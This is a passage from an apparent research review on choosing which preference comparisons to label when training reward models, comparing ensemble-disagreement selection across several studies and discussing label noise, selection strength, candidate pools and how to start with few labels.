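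A second experiment avoids this problem. Duan and colleagues applied the rule to about 1.06 million new solutions and kept 563,030 for labelling. They then continued training the same model on either 256,000 of those or 256,000 chosen at random from the whole pool. Training on the solutions the rule selected gave consistently better results.

### Reconciling the results

| Study | Reward predictor | Selection | Result against random choice |
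|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Three networks | One in ten random pairs | Worse on some tasks |
| Lee and colleagues | Three networks | 100 or 200 pairs per session | Better on a four-legged robot |
| Melo and colleagues, disagreement alone | Small networks on a frozen backbone | 320 pairs from up to 92,000 | No gain on Reddit, some on news |
| Melo and colleagues, with coverage | The same | The same | 33% and 68% fewer labels |
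| Dwaracherla and colleagues, double Thompson sampling | Small network on a frozen backbone | Two of 100 new replies for each prompt | Far fewer labels |
| Duan and colleagues | Heads on a backbone that trains | Every solution past a threshold | Half the labels |

The backbone doesn't explain why disagreement helped in some cases and not in others, since both happened with frozen backbones. When Melo and colleagues replaced their language model with ones of 70 and 140 billion parameters, disagreement alone still brought no benefit on Reddit posts, while the combined rule kept saving 31% to 33%. Gleave and Irving had suspected that shared pretraining made their ensemble's disagreement useless, but here the members shared an entire frozen network and their disagreement still improved the choice of labels. Separate pretraining might have improved it further, but none of these studies tested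 that.

Label noise determines whether ensemble disagreement has an advantage over a single model's confidence. In the robot tasks, the teacher's answers followed the true reward fairly closely, so a model that was unsure about a pair could usually learn from its label. The judge of mathematical steps was also fairly reliable, and a confidence threshold was useful there on its own. With human comparisons of summaries, low confidence often just means that the summaries are about equally good, so a selection rule has to separate this uncertainty from the kind that more labels would reduce.

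The strength of selection also matters. Picking 320 comparisons from 92,000 takes the most extreme 0.35%, which are likely to resemble one another. Melo and colleagues suggest that this redundancy contributed to Gleave and Irving's null result, but this is only partly convincing, because Gleave and Irving chose each comparison from 16 random ones, which would rarely include the same post twice. Such mild selection probably did more to limit the possible benefit than to cause repetition.

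Finally, the sources of candidates differ. A rule can nearly always find an informative pair among 100 new replies to each prompt, but a fixed pool may not contain one. In control tasks, candidates come from the current policy. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for reward learning, suggests that if the predictor happens to give a good but unfamiliar state a low reward, the policy learns to avoid that state, and the predictor never gets the comparisons that would correct it. An archive of recorded episodes is safer in this respect because its contents don't depend on the predictor.

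### When there are only a few labels

Most of these experiments used far too many labels to show whether disagreement helps when labels are scarce. The summary experiments used up to about 24,000 labels, and the mathematics experiment used more than 50,000. Even Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks used 700 comparisons, many times the 16 to 47 labelled episodes in the robot-arm data, although comparing two short clips takes only a few seconds.

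*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) comes closest. Its reward models were trained on comparisons of recorded behaviour from a HalfCheetah dataset, starting with 25, 50 or 100 random comparisons and adding ten per round. Choosing the added comparisons by disagreement beat choosing them at random in all three cases. The gain was largest with 50 initial comparisons, where disagreement scored 41.6 and random choice scored 34.2.

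The paper's explanation is that 25 comparisons are probably too few to train an ensemble that can estimate disagreement, while 100 are probably enough to learn a good reward without any selection. If so, disagreement is most useful in a fairly narrow range of label counts, which someone would have to know before collecting the labels. But the evidence comes from one simulated robot and one dataset, and a harder task could easily need more than 100 comparisons before random labels are enough.

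The first labels have to be chosen by some other rule, because an ensemble with no labels has learned nothing about the reward. The usual rule is to choose them at random, but this can fail when success is rare. If one episode in 20 succeeds, there is a 44% chance that 16 random labels contain no success. Every member then learns to predict failure for every episode. Random priors would keep the members disagreeing about unfamiliar episodes, but this would show only that those episodes differ from the labeled ones, not that they are likely to succeed.

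The studies deal with the start in several ways:

- Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of the robotics comparisons, and the first 500 in Atari, from an untrained policy. In Atari they also trained the predictor on these before the policy began to learn, to reduce the risk that an untrained predictor would set it on a bad course for good.
- Lee and colleagues first let the robot explore without any reward, so that the first clips would show more varied behaviour. Doubling or halving the number of early comparisons, with the total fixed, made little difference in most tasks.
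- *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* paired early clips with clips from an expert's demonstrations and automatically marked the expert as better. Each pair sent to the annotator produced two more labelled pairs for free.
- In the rule of Melo and colleagues, the coverage term dominated at first and the ensemble's disagreement gained influence as labels accumulated.

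For an archive with a few dozen labels, the last approach seems the most sensible, since it needs no new behaviour and relies on disagreement only once there is some basis for doing so. But it measures coverage in the backbone's features, so labelling a real grasp can make the rule less likely to select a hovering gripper for labelling.

Continuing to label some episodes at random would also allow a direct test of whether disagreement tracks error. One would record the ensemble's prediction and disagreement before each label arrives, use the label to calculate the prediction's error, and then compute the rank correlation between disagreement and error across episodes. Labels chosen for high disagreement are much less useful for this because they cover only the high end of the range. With 16 random labels, the correlation would have a standard error of about 0.26, so the test could only confirm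 a strong relation.
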